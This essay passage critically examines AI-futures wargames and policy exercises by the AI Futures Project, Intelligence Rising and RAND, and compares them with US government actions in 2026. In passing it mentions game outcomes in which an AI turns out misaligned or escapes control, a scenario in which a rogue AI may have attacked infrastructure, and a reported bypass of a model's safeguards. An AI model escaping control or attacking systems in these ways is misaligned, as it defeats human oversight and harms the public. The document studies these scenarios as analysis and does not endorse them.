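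Another objection is that at least some of the facilitators come from the organisation whose forecast the games seem to confirm. Adler notes that the dice roll for the AI's values reflects the organisers' own doubts about alignment. A game in which the AI turns out misaligned therefore adds no support for those doubts. But facilitators don't decide what players say. In Mowshowitz's game, for example, no ruling made the president ignore the company's warning about alignment. The objection therefore applies less to results the players negotiate than to results a facilitator must rule on, such as whether a hack succeeds or an AI escapes.

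Professional wargamers partly address this problem with a "white cell", a group whose only job in the game is to decide what happens. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) note in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that designers sometimes use one when players might doubt the facilitator. One player of the AI Futures game distrusted its quick rulings. If the game ended the same way under a white cell of people who expect AI progress to take decades, that would be much better evidence than another game run by the project's own staff.

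The players are also self-selected, through a sign-up form or a friend's recommendation, and most who have written about the games were already worried about AI. Such people might play too cautiously, which would make the races in the games stronger evidence about the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who run a similar game called Intelligence Rising, report that in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players had a background in AI safety.

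Worried people may well act out their fears, even if they don't simply act out their wishes. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless will play one that way and consider it realistic. The result then partly reflects what people interested in AI safety think of AI companies.

RAND's exercises provide more direct evidence that the choice of players affects the outcome. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which players advised an American president. China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claimed to have already reached it. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American research or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players'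 views on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also affected how much risk they would accept. If players' existing beliefs influence the choice between a race and a deal this much, an organiser can change how often races happen by inviting different people.

The remaining objection is that the AI Futures Project does not appear to have published an after-action report, meaning a written account of what happened in an exercise and what people learned from it. The organisers could answer that they built the exercise to help people think, and that players speak more freely when nobody is writing a report. Those are reasonable answers, but an anonymous tally wouldn't expose anyone, because it would need only the opening conditions, the AI's dice roll, the important rulings and who was in control at the end.

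Even a perfect count of the outcomes would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 3 games out of 30 ended in a world war, the underlying rate for games of this type could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent, and that range doesn't account for how such games relate to the real world. A count would still let outsiders check whether the endings people remember were typical.

### Whether other people's games agree

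Looking at games that other people designed is one way to address all four problems. If different rules, facilitators and players lead to the same result, it is harder to attribute that result to any one of them.

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In the later, structured version, four teams play two states and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to allocate its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either choice secret. Research moves along a fixed "technology tree" towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

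Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators each wrote down the patterns they had noticed, and a colleague who had not run any of the games then led them in grouping their answers. They had written reports of only 17 games, so much of the evidence is from memory. All three had also helped design the game, and they acknowledge pushing its stories in particular directions. The study reports what three experienced people think happened, but it describes how they reached their conclusions.

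In RAND's "Day After" exercises, by contrast, 10 to 16 people usually play senior members of the US National Security Council or draw on their own expertise. Experts brief them on a crisis, they discuss what to recommend to the president, and a second briefing then advances the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion. In October 2025 Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

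| | AI Futures games | Intelligence Rising | RAND's "Day After" exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | Four hours | About four and a half hours | Two hours |
| Players | 8–14, in separate roles | Usually 8–12, in four teams | 10–16, usually on one American committee |
| One turn covers | One to three months | Two years | One meeting in a crisis |
| What happens next depends on | The facilitator and dice | The facilitator, dice and a technology tree | A script |
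| Public record | A short summary and players' accounts | A study by the facilitators | After-action reports |

The closest match is on races and treaties. In "quite a few" games of Intelligence Rising, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. The facilitators say their fear of a war over AI grew significantly over the years. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Kokotajlo's players worry about a very similar kind of cheating, in which a party runs a secret data centre.

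The agreement between the two games is informative because they run at such different speeds. The AI Futures game gives its players about nine months before superhuman AI, whereas a single turn of Intelligence Rising lasts two years. Distrust ruined treaties in both, so the AI Futures game's short timeline is probably not the only cause. Players of Intelligence Rising were still under pressure, because its designers made progress faster than they really expected and gave teams victory conditions. Even so, the agreement seems to be the best support from any outside game for something the AI Futures organisers report.

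The two sets of games also roughly match on Taiwan. The AI Futures organisers report that an invasion "sometimes" happens. In about a third of the more recent games of Intelligence Rising, China invaded to seize the island's chip factories, which set back the Western companies but did not usually decide the game.

The AI Futures organisers write about power passing to a single leading company, whereas in Intelligence Rising several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the same final turn. Each team then rolls separately to determine whether its AI is safe, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. If three systems each had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, for example, all three would be safe only 51 per cent of the time.

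Part of this difference may come from the length of the turns. A nine-month lead is commanding in a game that lasts nine months, but in a game with two-year turns, the leading company will often finish on the same turn as its rivals. So the games don't settle whether one company or several will reach AGI. This matters because the danger is a single unaccountable winner in the first case and the least careful company in the second.

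Both sets of organisers describe governments as slow. In Intelligence Rising, government players mostly reacted to problems after they appeared, and some were still dealing with misinformation while companies pursued the most advanced AI. But the designers deliberately built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The game was therefore hardly neutral, though it is still of some interest that most government players didn't manage to act early.

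RAND's exercises can't test whether a government would be "asleep at the wheel" because each one starts by calling the officials into a room. They are better for finding out what a government would do once it was paying attention. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with unusually relevant players for this purpose. Fifteen to 20 senior officials took part in each exercise, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. They played cabinet ministers whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks.

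The ministers could not reliably judge the model's risks, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong product. An AI company might therefore gain power over a government that is paying full attention but can't check what the company tells it. The scenario encouraged this result, though the officials presumably know how much technical expertise their ministries have.

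The AI Futures games also leave out a kind of uncertainty that turned out to be decisive in another of RAND's scenarios. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs that began with a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players didn't know who was responsible, and what they wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

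- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before it spread.

A president can't easily mobilise against China and open up to it in the same week. In another exercise, players learned in the second turn that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own, but a real government might not find out so soon. The AI Futures game, by contrast, names China as the thief in its opening description. Its players may end up in a race partly because they know their rival from the start.

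Smith and colleagues also show that organisers can describe their players without naming them. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. RAND chose people for their careers and knowledge, which is better than using a sign-up form, but it also invited policymakers because they had shown an interest in AI.

Players tend to worry about what the organisers put in front of them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 people faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, and players in nearly all of them warned that AGI could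 displace whole categories of workers. Mass unemployment doesn't appear in the AI Futures organisers' list of outcomes. This difference doesn't show that mass unemployment is more likely in one game's world than in the other's.

All these organisers also assume that very powerful AI is near enough to rehearse for, that it could cause a catastrophe, and, except in the European exercises, that rivalry between the United States and China is central or close to it. Nobody seems to have run a comparable series in which AI progress stalls and the players have to deal with the disappointment.

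Three separate teams built different games, but the people involved overlap in outlook too. Most groups that played Intelligence Rising heard of it by word of mouth and had some connection to AI strategy or AI risk. The Robot Insurgency work drew on gifts from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and other funders of AI safety research, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

### When a rehearsal becomes a warning

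Sean Lawson, who writes about the history of cybersecurity policy, worries about what happens when other people hear about an exercise. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to a news report that AI companies were rehearsing for a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that journalists treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that if serious people are preparing for a disaster, it must be a serious possibility. He also argues that the companies get a story that may move Congress in a direction that suits them.

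Lawson cites a 1996 RAND exercise, an ancestor of the current "Day After" series, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. When the United States was at war with Iran thirty years later, Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. One war doesn't discredit a method, and an exercise can be worthwhile even if its scenario never happens. Lawson acknowledges that planning is valuable and that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic.

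Lawson's essay was aimed at the AI companies' planning, but the mistake it describes is also easy to make with the AI Futures games. A reader who learns that 25 exercises informed *AI 2027* may count them as 25 pieces of support for its plot, even though the later games started partway through that plot. The project could discourage this by saying which parts of the story the games changed.

### What Washington did in 2026

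Neither the organisers nor the outlets that covered American AI policy in 2026 seem to have compared it with the games. A rough comparison is still possible because the US government took three relevant actions within about six weeks.

In May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration was discussing a formal review of new AI models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at developing ways to attack software that the government considered it a national security risk. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

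On 2 June the president set up a framework for voluntary oversight by executive order. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published in Just Security, calls this improvisation. It cites a report that the Commerce Department's order followed concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

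Some of this resembles the games. The government reacted to abilities that already existed, as government players usually did in Intelligence Rising. It apparently acted on a company's warning, much as the European ministers depended on their developer. But it went from a voluntary framework to a recall in ten days, and a facilitator might have hesitated to allow a player such a sudden change.

The June order also somewhat weakens one of the AI Futures Project's reasons for starting the game where it does. The organisers thought major government intervention was unlikely before a company had built an automated research engineer. But in April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that even the automation of programming was about two years away, and by June the government had in effect taken a leading company's best models off the market. The organisers could reply that by "major" they meant something more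 like a takeover of the company. If so, the order doesn't contradict them, but it suggests that a game could plausibly open with the government already involved.

Three actions by one administration, two of them prompted by one company's models, can't establish much. They are also easy to fit to the games after the fact. The organisers' list allows for governments that fail to react to the takeoff, and players' stories include a government that seized the leading company, so almost anything Washington did in 2026 would have resembled some game. The organisers could set themselves a harder test by recording, before each game, what they expect real governments to do over the following year.
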